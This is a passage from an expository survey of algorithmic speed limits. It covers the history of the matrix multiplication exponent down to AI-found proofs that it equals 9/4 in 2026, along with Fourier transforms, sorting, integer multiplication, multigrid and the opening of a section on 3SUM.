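The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, but the letters can also stand for blocks of a larger matrix, and adding large blocks takes far fewer operations than multiplying them. A 1,024×1,024 matrix splits into four 512×512 blocks, which split again in the same way. After ten rounds the blocks are single numbers, and the total is 7¹⁰, or about 282 million multiplications, instead of 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion. In general, multiplying two matrices of size n = 2^k takes 7^k = n^(log₂ 7)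 multiplications. The additions change only the constant factor, so ω is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

The same recursion works for other block sizes. If r multiplications are enough for v×v matrices, then ω ≤ log r / log v. *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) notes that 2×2 matrices cannot be multiplied with fewer than seven multiplications, so lower exponents required different building blocks. Slightly larger blocks don't help much. Even the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices, which AI search found in 2025, gives only ω ≤ 2.79.

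### Records from 1969 to 2026

The upper bound fell by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990, and by 0.0043 between 1990 and August 2026. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) made the last reduction in the second period, in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. The table's records up to that point are from Zadeh's *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026), and the last two are from Li's *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026).

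| Year | Who | Upper bound on ω | Distance above 9/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 0.557 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.796 | 0.546 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.780 | 0.530 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 0.272 |
| 1982 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.496 | 0.246 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 | 0.229 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 0.1255 |
| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | 0.1237 |
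| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 0.1229 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 | 0.1229 |
| 2021 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.372860 | 0.1229 |
| 2023 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 0.1219 |
| 2024 | Vassilevska Williams and colleagues | 2.371552 | 0.1216 |
| 2025 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 0.1213 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 0.1212 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 0.008 |
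| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 0 |

By August 2026 the method behind the records had become a numerical optimisation problem. Any valid choice of parameters proves an upper bound on ω, so a better optimiser gives a better bound. Dupont and colleagues added one level of recursion, which raised the number of parameters from about 25,000 to 7 million. Optimisation techniques from machine learning lowered the bound by about 0.000097. The team then improved the optimiser using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the versions that score best. This brought the total reduction to 0.000162.

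The team expected further modest gains of this kind but thought larger ones would probably need new mathematical ideas. Zadeh lowered the bound by another 0.000018 in a paper dated 6 October, the day OpenAI published its proof of the 9/4 bound.

### Tensor rank

Theorists describe matrix multiplication with a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 2×2 matrices, one axis lists the four entries of the first matrix, another those of the second, and the third those of the answer. A cell contains 1 if the product of its two input entries is a term in its output entry, and 0 otherwise. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the textbook method.

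Each of Strassen's multiplications contributes a simple pattern to this table. For instance, p₁ = af − ah goes into both right-hand entries of the answer, so it puts 1 in two cells and −1 in two others. Only one of these four numbers belongs in the table (af in the top right), and the other products cancel the rest. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such patterns that add up to it, which is seven for 2×2 matrices. Strassen later showed that any algebraic algorithm for matrix multiplication yields a bound on tensor rank with the same exponent, so researchers can study the exponent through rank alone.

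Two later ideas made low ranks easier to find. In 1979 Dario Bini and colleagues allowed an error that vanishes as a parameter λ shrinks to zero. Removing the error at the end does not change the exponent. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage showed that computing unrelated products together can take fewer multiplications than computing them separately. Multiplying a column of 4 numbers by a row of 4 takes 16 multiplications, and multiplying a row of 9 by a column of 9 takes 9. Computing both together takes 17 multiplications instead of 25 if Bini's kind of error is allowed.

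To turn such savings into an exponent, let the volume of a matrix product be the number of multiplications in the textbook method, so that an E×H matrix times an H×L matrix has volume E·H·L. Schönhage proved that if r multiplications are enough for independent products with volumes V₁, V₂ and so on, then

V₁^(ω/3) + V₂^(ω/3) + … ≤ r

The power ω/3 appears because an n×n product has volume n³ and takes about n^ω operations. In the example, 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, so ω is at most about 2.548. Schönhage's best construction gave a bound of 2.522.

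### The laser method

Strassen's laser method of 1986 made it possible to use products that are not independent. Li explains it with the problem that Strassen used, now called the Strassen tensor. The inputs are two numbers, x₀ and y₀, and two lists, x₁ to x_q and y₁ to y_q. The task is to compute, for each i,

z_i = x₀y_i + x_i y₀

This seems to take 2q multiplications. However,

(x₀ + λx_i)(y₀ + λy_i) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀y_i + x_i y₀) + λ²x_i y_i

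Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ leaves z_i plus an error that vanishes as λ shrinks. The product x₀y₀ is the same for every i, so q + 1 multiplications are enough, which for q = 5 is 6 instead of 10.

The Strassen tensor combines two small matrix products, a number times a list and a list times a number. Because both contribute to the same outputs, Schönhage's inequality does not apply. Strassen got around this by nesting the problem inside itself, much as his 1969 algorithm nests blocks within blocks, and then discarding most of the result.

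He nested the problem n times and combined it with two other versions, in which the inputs and outputs trade roles. The construction takes (q + 1)^(3n) multiplications. It contains 8^n matrix products, each of volume q^(3n), arranged like the block products in a 2^n × 2^n matrix multiplication. The product labelled (i, j, k) multiplies block (i, j) of one matrix by block (j, k) of the other and adds the result to block (i, k) of the answer.

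Strassen then kept only the products whose labels add up to a fixed total, s. Multiplying each product by λ^((i+j+k−s)²) leaves these unchanged, because the exponent is zero, and makes all the others vanish as λ shrinks. Any two labels of a surviving product determine the third, so no two survivors share a block. About 4^n independent products remain, and Schönhage's inequality gives

4^n · q^(nω) ≤ (q + 1)^(3n), so 4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³ and ω ≤ log((q + 1)³ / 4) / log q

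For q = 5, this is log 54 / log 5, or about 2.479.

Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd strengthened the laser method and applied it to a richer tensor, now named after them, to get an upper bound of 2.388 on the exponent. They then analysed two copies of the tensor together, which let them merge some of the matrix products into larger ones and lowered the bound to 2.376. Every further record up to August 2026 came from a more elaborate analysis of the same tensor.

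This whole line of work uses variants of the laser method on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor, and Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved in 2014 that such variants cannot bring the upper bound on the exponent below 2.3078. The record was then 0.065 above that limit, and improvements over the next twelve years closed less than 3% of the gap.

### The untwisting lemma

The laser method throws away nearly all of the products it starts with, keeping 4^n out of 8^n. Merging them into one large matrix product would save far more, but Coppersmith and Winograd had already described the obstacle. When the Strassen tensor is nested once, the middle part of the result is a q×q table of outputs:

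z_ij = x_i y_j + x′_j y′_i

Here the x factor determines the row in one term and the column in the other, whereas in the product of a q×2 matrix and a 2×q matrix, which also gives a q×q table with two terms per entry, it determines the row in both. Swapping i and j in the x′y′ term would remove this difference, but both terms share the same outputs, so the swap would put the x′y′ products in the wrong entries.

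OpenAI's model found a way around the obstacle. Li formulates the key step as the untwisting lemma. Suppose h copies of a problem write to the same outputs, but each copy has the outputs in a different order. The lemma shows that, after enough nesting, these copies are as useful as h copies with the outputs in the same order, which merge into one larger product.

The proof uses polynomial multiplication as a helper. For two copies, the helper multiplies polynomials in a variable t and ignores t⁴ and all higher powers, which takes four multiplications with a vanishing error. Every input now has a power of t, and inputs with t^j and t^k contribute to an output with t^(j+k). A filter like Strassen's keeps only the combinations with j + k = 2 in one copy and j + k = 3 in the other. The two copies' outputs now have different powers of t, so each copy's outputs can be reordered without affecting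 the other's.

Each copy also retains at least three combinations of j and k, more than the two that a merged product needs. Four twisted pairs therefore produce two merged products, so each product requires two pairs instead of one. The proof removes this factor of two by nesting the problem many times before using the helper, since the factor then applies only once to the whole.

The lemma works directly on the Strassen tensor. Nesting it 2n times costs (q + 1)^(2n) multiplications and produces 4^n parts. The largest group consists of parts that are identical except for the order of their outputs. It makes up only a small share of the total, but the share shrinks too slowly to affect the exponent. Merging the group gives a single matrix product with a volume of about 4^n · q^(2n), or (2q)^(2n), and therefore

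(2q)^(ω/3) ≤ q + 1, so ω ≤ 3 · log(q + 1) / log(2q)

For q = 3, this is 3 · log 4 / log 6, or just over 2.321.

The laser method's inequality was 4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. This one is equivalent to 2^ω · q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³, which is stronger because 2^ω > 4 whenever ω > 2. With this single change, the Strassen tensor of 1986 gives a better bound than the Coppersmith–Winograd analysis does after 36 years of refinements.

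Li had conjectured a statement equivalent to the lemma in the spring of 2026, partly because it would imply this bound. Several attempts to prove it failed, including computational experiments and consultations with AI models. So at least one specialist had identified the missing step months before OpenAI's proof.

### From 2.322 to 9/4

OpenAI published its results on ω in three preprints on 6 October 2026. Two are dated 24 September. One of these uses the laser method to improve the old bound slightly, and the other proves an upper bound of 2.258 for matrices of complex numbers. The third, dated 2 October, proves an upper bound of 9/4. The preprints were part of a release of 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, by Xie's count in *What the Machine Invented* (2026).

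The proof of 9/4 starts from ordinary polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with p coefficients each takes p² multiplications by the textbook method, but 2p − 1 are enough. An algorithm can evaluate both polynomials at 2p − 1 points, multiply the values and reconstruct the answer from the results. The proof then converts this cheap problem into matrix multiplication with two exchange rules, in which f is a polynomial with a coefficients:

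- Two multiplications of f by polynomials with b coefficients can do the work of one with b + 1 coefficients and one with b − 1.
- One multiplication of f by a polynomial with 3b + a − 1 coefficients can do the work of three with b coefficients. In one of the three, an input and the output trade roles.

Repeated use of these rules leads to polynomials with a single coefficient. Multiplying f by one of these is already a simple matrix product, a list times a number. The untwisting lemma merges the pieces. Li shows that the matrix volume obtained in this way grows by a factor of at least (1 + 2/(3p))² when the number of coefficients rises from p to p + 1, which compounds to at least p^(4/3). The cost is 2p − 1, so

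(p^(4/3))^(ω/3) ≤ 2p − 1

The left side is p^(4ω/9). If 4ω/9 were greater than 1, it would exceed the right side for large p. Hence ω ≤ 9/4.

The barrier at 2.3078 does not apply to this argument because it covers only methods that fix a set of variables and then discard some of the products. The helper in the untwisting lemma mixes the coefficients in a way those methods do not allow.

### Simpler proofs and a new barrier

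OpenAI's proof established the exponent without giving an algorithm. Researchers published several other versions within five weeks. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the result from complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) did the same, using a variant of a tool that Coppersmith and Winograd introduced. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) supplied an algorithm.

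Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave a constructive proof that ends, like Strassen's first algorithm, in a fixed recipe for blocks. Its basic step obtains c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications by making one of the polynomials in each multiplication slightly longer. The resulting exponent can be anything above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

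This exponent is about 2.367 for c = 10, already below the record of August 2026, and 2.261 for c = 100. It approaches 9/4 as c grows. Pass describes the algorithm as galactic because its constant factors are enormous.

The new ideas also improved the bounds for multiplying non-square matrices. Amanov and colleagues point out that multiplying an n²×n matrix by an n×n² matrix takes only about n⁴ operations. The product has n⁴ entries, so there is little room to reduce the order of growth.

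They also proved a new barrier for the method, showing that no combination of the proof's current ingredients can give a bound below 9/4 for square matrices. As of late October, there was no proof that a different method could not reach 2. Li noted that an older type of barrier, which limits what any single tensor can achieve, weakens as the polynomials get longer and does not exclude an exponent of 2 for polynomial multiplication as a whole.

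### A lower bound of 9/4

OpenAI ruled out this possibility on 24 November 2026 with a 111-page proof that ω equals 9/4 over every field. Maier (2026) describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², exceeded n² by just a constant factor, so they established only that ω ≥ 2.

The proof is by contradiction. If a matrix multiplication algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress networks of small components that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually be smaller than a separately proved minimum size, so no such algorithm can exist.

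The paper also gives a lower bound, for every n, of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n×n matrices, not counting additions. The computer-checked version of the proof covers the exponent but not this bound.

No later record for ω is possible, but algorithms can still improve at particular sizes. For n = 1,024, Strassen's method uses 282 million multiplications and the lower bound is about 3 million, so the count could fall by a factor of up to 95. The bound is also far from exact for small matrices. For 2×2 matrices, it is only three multiplications, but the true minimum is seven.

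The theorem applies to algorithms that only do arithmetic on the entries. An algorithm that also uses the individual bits of the entries falls outside this model, just as counting sort falls outside the comparison model of sorting.

### What the record suggested in August 2026

OpenAI's 9/4 preprint lowered the bound from 2.371177 to 2.25 less than seven weeks after Dupont and colleagues' paper. This drop of 0.121 was about 28 times the total improvement over the previous 36 years. An observer who extended the curve in August 2026 would have expected almost no further progress. A drop this large would have taken about a thousand years at the average pace since 1990, or about 400 at the faster pace since 2021.

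Since 2014, there had been good evidence that progress had flattened near 2.37 because the method was exhausted. All the records since 1990 had used the same tensor, and the barrier at 2.3078 showed that the usual techniques could not take it much further. The flat curve could easily have been mistaken for saturation, especially since ever more computation was producing ever smaller gains, but no lower bound ruled out a better exponent. Dupont and colleagues were right that a large improvement would need new ideas, although nothing in the record indicated when they would arrive.

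Estimates of the remaining headroom were less accurate. According to Maier, many researchers expected ω to be 2. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021), "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful." Renfei Zhou, a co-author of the 2024 record, said in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the work aimed to find out how close to 2 one could get. If ω had been 2, the headroom in August 2026 would have been 0.371, three times its actual size.

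In hindsight, researchers had covered 83% of the distance from 3 to 9/4 by 1990 and 84% by August 2026. They covered the remaining 16% that autumn. Anyone who took the October breakthrough as a sign that the exponent would keep falling towards 2 would have been proved wrong within seven weeks.

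## Fourier transforms, integer multiplication, sorting and multigrid

The proof that ω is 9/4 put matrix multiplication in a small group of problems whose order of growth cannot be improved. Comparison sorting and multigrid, a method for solving physics equations on a grid, have belonged to that group for decades. Until autumn 2026, many specialists would have added the Fourier transform and integer multiplication, because the best algorithms for both took about n log n steps, but it turned out that both could still be improved. In all four fields, programmers also kept finding gains that don't change the order of growth.

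### Sorting

The counting argument that gave the lower bound for 1,000 items works for any n. There are n! possible orders, so the bound is log₂(n!) comparisons. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

log₂(n!) = log₂ 1 + log₂ 2 + … + log₂ n ≈ n log₂ n − 1.443n

Merge sort uses at most m − 1 comparisons to produce a merged list of m items. For a full sort of n items, where n is a power of two, this adds up to at most n log₂ n − n + 1. Any comparison sort needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. Both formulas have the leading term n log₂ n, so the gap between them becomes a smaller share of the total as lists get longer.

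| Items | Lower bound | Merge sort, worst case | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 5.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 18,488,885 | 18,951,425 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 28.45 billion | 28.93 billion | 1.7% |

In 1959 Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published a method that sorts 1,000 items with at most 8,641 comparisons, 1.3% above the lower bound. Programmers rarely use it, because the extra work of moving items outweighs the comparisons it saves.

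Running time had far more room to improve than the number of comparisons. On a modern processor, comparing two items is fast, but fetching data from main memory is slow. In the 1990s, Anthony LaMarca and Richard Ladner made merge sort, quicksort and heapsort faster by rearranging them to make better use of the cache, a small, fast memory next to the processor. Although radix sort takes linear time, it was slower than the best comparison sorts in their tests because it used the cache poorly.

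Wrong guesses are the other major source of delay. A processor starts on the next instructions before a comparison has finished, so it has to guess the outcome, and it loses many cycles when it guesses wrong. Sorting is especially prone to this because the most informative comparisons have two equally likely outcomes, and the processor guesses those wrong half the time. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen item, the pivot. An even split needs the fewest comparisons, but Kanela Kaligosi and Peter Sanders showed in 2006 that a deliberately uneven split can be faster because its outcomes are easier to predict.

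Branch-free code avoids the guessing by using the result of a comparison as a number in a calculation, such as the address to write to. Three programs show how much such changes gained:

- Super scalar sample sort (Sanders and Sebastian Winkel, 2004) combined branch-free code with better use of the cache. It was up to twice as fast as the GCC compiler's standard C++ sort on an Itanium 2 processor.
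- BlockQuicksort (Stefan Edelkamp and Armin Weiss, 2016) compares a block of 128 items with the pivot, stores the results and only then moves the items. It sorted over 80% more random integers per second than GCC's standard sort.
- Vqsort (Jan Wassenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once. It was up to 20 times as fast as standard library sorts, though it sorts simple numbers rather than arbitrary records.

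None of these gains came from getting closer to log₂(n!). The last gain, like the GPU gains in linear programming, depends on hardware features that older machines lacked. More recently, the AI system AlphaDev found slightly shorter routines for sorting a few items.

### The fast Fourier transform and its constant factor

The discrete Fourier transform breaks a signal down into waves of different frequencies. From n samples x₀, x₁ and so on, it computes n outputs

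y_k = x₀ + x₁w^k + x₂w^(2k) + … + x_(n−1)w^((n−1)k)

where w is a complex number whose nth power is 1. Computing each output separately takes on the order of n² operations, as LibreTexts' *Review of the Cooley Tukey FFT* explains.

James Cooley and John Tukey's fast Fourier transform (FFT) of 1965 splits the samples into those with even and odd positions and transforms each half. If E and O are the results, then

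y_k = E_k + w^k O_k

y_(k+n/2) = E_k − w^k O_k

The product w^k O_k is used in two outputs, so combining the halves takes n/2 complex multiplications and n complex additions, or 5n operations on real numbers. The algorithm splits each half the same way until single samples remain, which takes log₂ n rounds and 5n log₂ n operations in total. For 1,024 samples, this comes to 51,200 operations, compared with more than 8 million for the direct method.

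Later researchers kept the order of growth but lowered the constant from 5. Yavne reached 4 in 1968, a record that stood for more than three decades. A program by James Van Buskirk then found a slightly lower count, and Johnson and Frigo (2007) matched it with a simple recursive algorithm in *A modified split-radix FFT with fewer arithmetic operations*. The current constant, 15/4, comes from Alman and Rao's *Faster Walsh-Hadamard and Discrete Fourier Transforms from Matrix Non-rigidity*. They also cut the operation count for the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative that needs only additions and subtractions, by a twenty-fourth. They believe this is the first improvement on the standard algorithm for that transform.

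| Year | Who | Constant before n log₂ n | Fall since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Cooley and Tukey | 5 | – |
| 1968 | Yavne | 4 | 20% |
| 2007 | Johnson and Frigo | 34/9 (3.78) | 5.6% |
| 2023 | Alman and Rao | 15/4 (3.75) | 0.7% |

This record looks like saturation, and a 1973 theorem by Jacques Morgenstern seemed to support that. He proved that the transform needs at least (n/2) log₂ n steps if each step multiplies two earlier values by constants no larger than 1 and adds the results. The FFT satisfies this condition, but nobody had proved a comparable bound for algorithms that may use larger constants.

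### A transform below n log n

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a Fourier transform algorithm that takes O(n(log n)^(1−δ)) operations, where δ = 10⁻¹³. Morgenstern's theorem still holds, because the new algorithm may use constants of any size. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, notes that the FFT has lost its place as the fastest method only "in some VERY theoretical sense". OpenAI did not beat most of the presumed limits it tested, and Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) points out that OpenAI's AI solved under 10% of the problems it attempted.

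*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains the central idea as OpenAI applied it to integer multiplication. If the number of samples is a product of different primes, such as 3 × 5, the samples fit into a grid with one axis per prime. Transforming along each axis in turn gives the full transform. These short transforms consist largely of steps that combine two values, and the algorithm takes such steps along many axes at the same time. Taking a step along k axes at once amounts to a Walsh–Hadamard transform of a k-dimensional cube with 2^k values.

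The usual method makes k passes over the cube, one per axis. To save passes, the algorithm gives each cube a row of k marks and flips one mark with each pass. A cube can start with any marks but must finish with the opposite ones. Suppose one cube starts with only its first axis marked, and another starts with none marked. If additions and subtractions swap the two cubes partway through, each place needs only k − 1 flips, which would save two passes out of 2k. But the algorithm can add cubes only while their marks match, and making them match takes two passes.

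With two cubes, then, nothing is gained. Larger arrangements come out slightly ahead. Yao and Liu (2026), in *A Numerical Refinement of an Exact Discrete Fourier Transform Bound*, use a circuit whose jobs would take 239,886 passes separately. The circuit needs 239,134, about 0.3% fewer. Nesting it inside itself, much as Strassen nested blocks, turns this small saving into a lower power of the logarithm. If the size of a transform is its number of axes, the lowest power the circuit can approach is the t at which

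sum of (size of each transform the circuit performs)^t = sum of (size of each job)^t

At t = 1, the left side is 0.3% smaller than the right. Lowering t shrinks large terms more than small ones, and the circuit performs many small transforms, including 41,946 of size 1. The two sides therefore become equal at t ≈ 0.99698.

The nesting also makes the algorithm galactic. Yao and Liu's construction multiplies the circuit by itself 11,640 times, and the resulting jobs have at least 21^11,640 axes, a number with more than 15,000 digits.

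Soon after OpenAI's release, programmers began competing to raise the saving, δ. The website Big O Speedrun tracked the early records and whether anyone had checked them in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

| Date in 2026 | Saving in the exponent of log n | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 0.0000000000001 | OpenAI's first version |
| 9 October | 0.000747 | claimed |
| 11 October | 0.00102 | checked in Lean |
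| by November | 0.0030201659 | checked in Lean |
| 24 November | 0.5 | checked in Lean, different model |

The saving stayed at zero for 61 years and then jumped. It grew about ten-billion-fold within five days and tripled over the following weeks, then almost stopped growing. Yao and Liu improved on the previous certified value by 0.0000000059, and they calculated that their circuit could never get past about 0.00302016598, less than a ten-billionth above the value they had reached.

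Only the circuit had reached its limit, although this looked almost exactly like saturation of the problem. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that the minimum number of gates is n√(log n), up to arbitrarily small powers of log n. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result covers linear circuits, in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Someone outside OpenAI has rebuilt and rechecked the formal proof. In this model, the largest possible saving in the exponent of log n is exactly one half, more than 160 times what the contest had reached. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the contest's model also counts the work of preparing constants and handling memory. Even so, the contest's ceiling clearly came from one construction and gave no information about the limit of the problem.

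### Integer multiplication

Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Mathematicians believed for millennia that no method could be faster, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved them wrong in 1960 by finding a way to replace four multiplications with three (Murtagh, 2026, *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*).

To multiply 1234 by 5678, split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. Two of the products are 12 × 56 = 672 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. The remaining part, 12 × 78 + 34 × 56, seems to need two more, but one is enough:

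(12 + 34) × (56 + 78) − 672 − 2,652 = 2,840

The answer is 6,720,000 + 284,000 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. When the trick is repeated on smaller and smaller parts, the running time grows as n^1.585. The Toom–Cook method splits each number into k parts and uses 2k − 1 multiplications instead of k², which lowers the exponent to 1.465 for three parts and 1.365 for five.

Faster methods for multiplying very long numbers use Fourier transforms. They treat the digits of each number as samples, transform both lists, multiply matching entries, transform the result back and carry. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen developed an algorithm of this kind in 1971 and conjectured that two n-digit numbers could be multiplied in on the order of n log n steps.

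| Year | Who | Order of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Karatsuba | n^1.585 |
| 1971 | Schönhage and Strassen | n log n log log n |
| 2007 | Fürer | n log n · 2^O(log* n) |
| 2019 | Harvey and van der Hoeven | n log n |
| 2026 | OpenAI | n(log n)^(1−ε) |

Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm to reduce n to 1 or less, and it is at most 5 for any n that could occur in practice.

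In *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, Harvey and van der Hoeven proved, without relying on unproved assumptions, that integers can be multiplied in O(n log n) time on multitape Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on several tapes. A companion paper gave a simpler algorithm that depends on a conjecture about primes, according to *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019). The n log n bound also applies to circuits of logic gates, as *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) notes.

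Several things suggested that n log n was the limit for integer multiplication. *Faster Integer Multiplication* (2009), which presents Fürer's algorithm, mentions a matching lower bound under restrictive conditions and says the prevailing conjecture is that n log n is optimal. Peyman Afshani and colleagues later proved that multiplication circuits need on the order of n log n gates if a conjecture in network coding is true, as cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* explains. The conjecture implies, roughly, that mixing messages cannot increase the capacity of a network whose links carry traffic both ways. Without it, no known lower bound for multiplication circuits exceeds order n.

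n log n also seemed optimal partly because it is neat. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) calls it pretty enough to be optimal and the new running time too ugly. The same post judged 9/4 a plausible final value for ω a month before OpenAI proved it, so neatness was a good guide to matrix multiplication but a bad one to integer multiplication.

OpenAI's algorithm builds on Harvey and van der Hoeven's and covers both Turing machines and circuits. In the first version, ε was 2⁻¹⁸². Harvey, one of the few people who fully understand the earlier algorithm, examined the new one in a note of 20 October, *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026). He tried to read OpenAI's paper, gave up and asked an AI model to explain it. After two weeks of hard work, he understood only a small part. He judged the bound "plausible"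 but had not checked most of the details and knew of no formal proof.

Five days later, Computational Complexity reported that outside contributors had verified the algorithm in Lean and raised the saving to 2^−14.38, or about 0.00005. In November, Kayal, Mittal and colleagues (2026) still treated the circuit version as an assumption in *Improved Exact and Approximate Quantum Fourier Transforms from Multiplication*. If the circuit version holds, the network-coding conjecture is false, because the conjecture rules out such small circuits.

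Harvey argues that the improvement is enormous however small ε is. Fürer's gain over Schönhage and Strassen was a factor smaller than log log n, and later gains were much smaller still. Any fixed positive power of log n eventually outgrows all of them. He suggests defining an exponent of integer multiplication, the lowest power of log n that an algorithm can approach. Researchers know only that it lies between 0 and a value just below 1.

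Progress was even faster on multiplication than on transforms. By 12 October, Big O Speedrun listed a saving of 0.00152 that people had checked and a claimed saving of 0.0016, up from about 10⁻⁵⁵ six days earlier. This increase mostly shows how far the first proof was from making the best use of its idea.

Entrants also kept refining weaker constructions. On 14 October, Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı (2026) raised the record for one of them by 0.2%, to 0.0000413, in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors*. They call the result conditional but don't state the condition. Their computer search removed parts of a circuit in 15 rounds. The number removed per round fell from 8 to 2 by the tenth round, so the search seemed close to the best possible circuit. One further change then created new options, and rounds 12 to 14 removed 8, 9 and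 12 parts.

For users, the main improvements came from algorithms whose running time grows faster than n log n. GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on long numbers, relies heavily on Schönhage and Strassen's algorithm, and according to cp4space, the n log n algorithm overtakes it only for unimaginably large numbers. Toom–Cook remains the better choice for a wide range of shorter numbers. *Long Rational and Gaussian Integer Multiplication* (Spiizer and Steiner, 2026) reports that Toom–Cook's constant factor, when numbers are split into five parts, fell from 82.75 in 1993 to 40.25 in 2022, and the paper's own version lowers it to 33.75. In the paper's tests, the new method ran up to 29% faster than GMP.

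Part of this gain came from getting around a proved limit. A Toom–Cook algorithm that splits each number into k parts and uses only ordinary integers needs at least 2k − 5 divisions by numbers that are not powers of two, and such divisions are slow. Spiizer and Steiner convert the problem to Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers), which the theorem does not cover. For five parts, their algorithm needs three of these slow divisions instead of five.

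### Multigrid

Engineers often model heat or pressure by covering a region with a grid and solving for the value at each of n points. In the simplest equations, each value must equal the average of its neighbours plus a known amount. A natural approach is to sweep over the grid repeatedly, moving each value two-thirds of the way towards that sum.

Sweeping removes some errors much faster than others. On a line divided into 100 intervals, each sweep shrinks errors by a factor of at least three if they change sharply from point to point. An error shaped like one broad hump shrinks by only 0.03% per sweep, so reducing it tenfold takes about 7,000 sweeps.

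Multigrid makes a few sweeps to smooth the error and then moves to a grid with twice the spacing. A hump in the remaining error spans half as many points there, so sweeps remove it faster. The method repeats this on coarser and coarser grids, solves the problem exactly on the coarsest, and carries the corrections back to the finer grids. In two dimensions, each grid has a quarter as many points as the one before, so a sweep over all of them takes at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 as much work as a sweep over the finest grid alone.

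For well-behaved equations, one such cycle reduces the error by a constant factor, often around ten, whatever the grid size. If the solver starts on the coarsest grid and uses each solution as the first guess for the next finer one, a cycle or two per grid is enough, so the total work is O(n). Radii Fedorenko described the idea in the early 1960s, and Achi Brandt made it practical in the 1970s.

For a cube with k points per side, elimination methods of the 1940s took on the order of k⁷ operations, and multigrid takes on the order of k³. At k = 64, the ratio is about 17 million, ignoring constant factors. The order of growth cannot fall further, because any method has to write down k³ values. This lower bound is trivial to prove, unlike the one for matrix multiplication. Only the constant factor can still improve. Brandt's target for a good solver was fewer than ten times the operations needed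 to evaluate the equations once, so a solver that meets it has little arithmetic left to save.

Most later progress extended that efficiency to harder problems or made better use of hardware. Algebraic multigrid, developed in the 1980s, builds its coarser levels from the equations themselves, so it works on irregular meshes. Programmers also cut memory traffic by combining several sweeps into one pass over the data or storing some values with fewer digits.

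More accurate formulas for approximating the equations can save even more work. Halving the grid spacing cuts the error fourfold with a standard second-order formula and sixteenfold with a fourth-order one. To make the error 10,000 times smaller in three dimensions, the second-order formula needs a million times as many points, while the fourth-order formula needs only a thousand times as many. The fourth-order formula takes somewhat more computation per point, and its accuracy depends on the solution being smooth. The linear lower bound assumes a fixed grid, but an engineer who wants a given accuracy can choose a method that needs fewer points.

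## 3SUM, shortest paths and 3-SAT after decades without progress

Many specialists guessed that n log n was the limit for Fourier transforms and integer multiplication, but little depended on the guess. For 3SUM, all-pairs shortest paths and 3-SAT, theorists stated the apparent limits as formal hypotheses and derived hundreds of other results from them. Algorithms discovered by AI models and published in October 2026 refuted all three hypotheses.

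### The problems and their simple algorithms

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. Testing every triple takes on the order of n³ steps, but sorting the numbers first allows a much faster search. Suppose the sorted numbers are −7, −3, 1, 2, 5 and 8. To cancel −7, two of the others must add up to 7. The search starts with the smallest and largest of the others, −3 and 8. Their sum, 5, is too small, so −3 is replaced with the next number up, 1. The sum is now 9, which is too large, so 8 is replaced with the next number down, 5. The sum of 1 and 5 is too small again, and moving up from 1 to 2 gives 2 + 5 = 7. Repeating this for each of the n numbers takes at most n moves each time, so the whole search takes O(n²) time.

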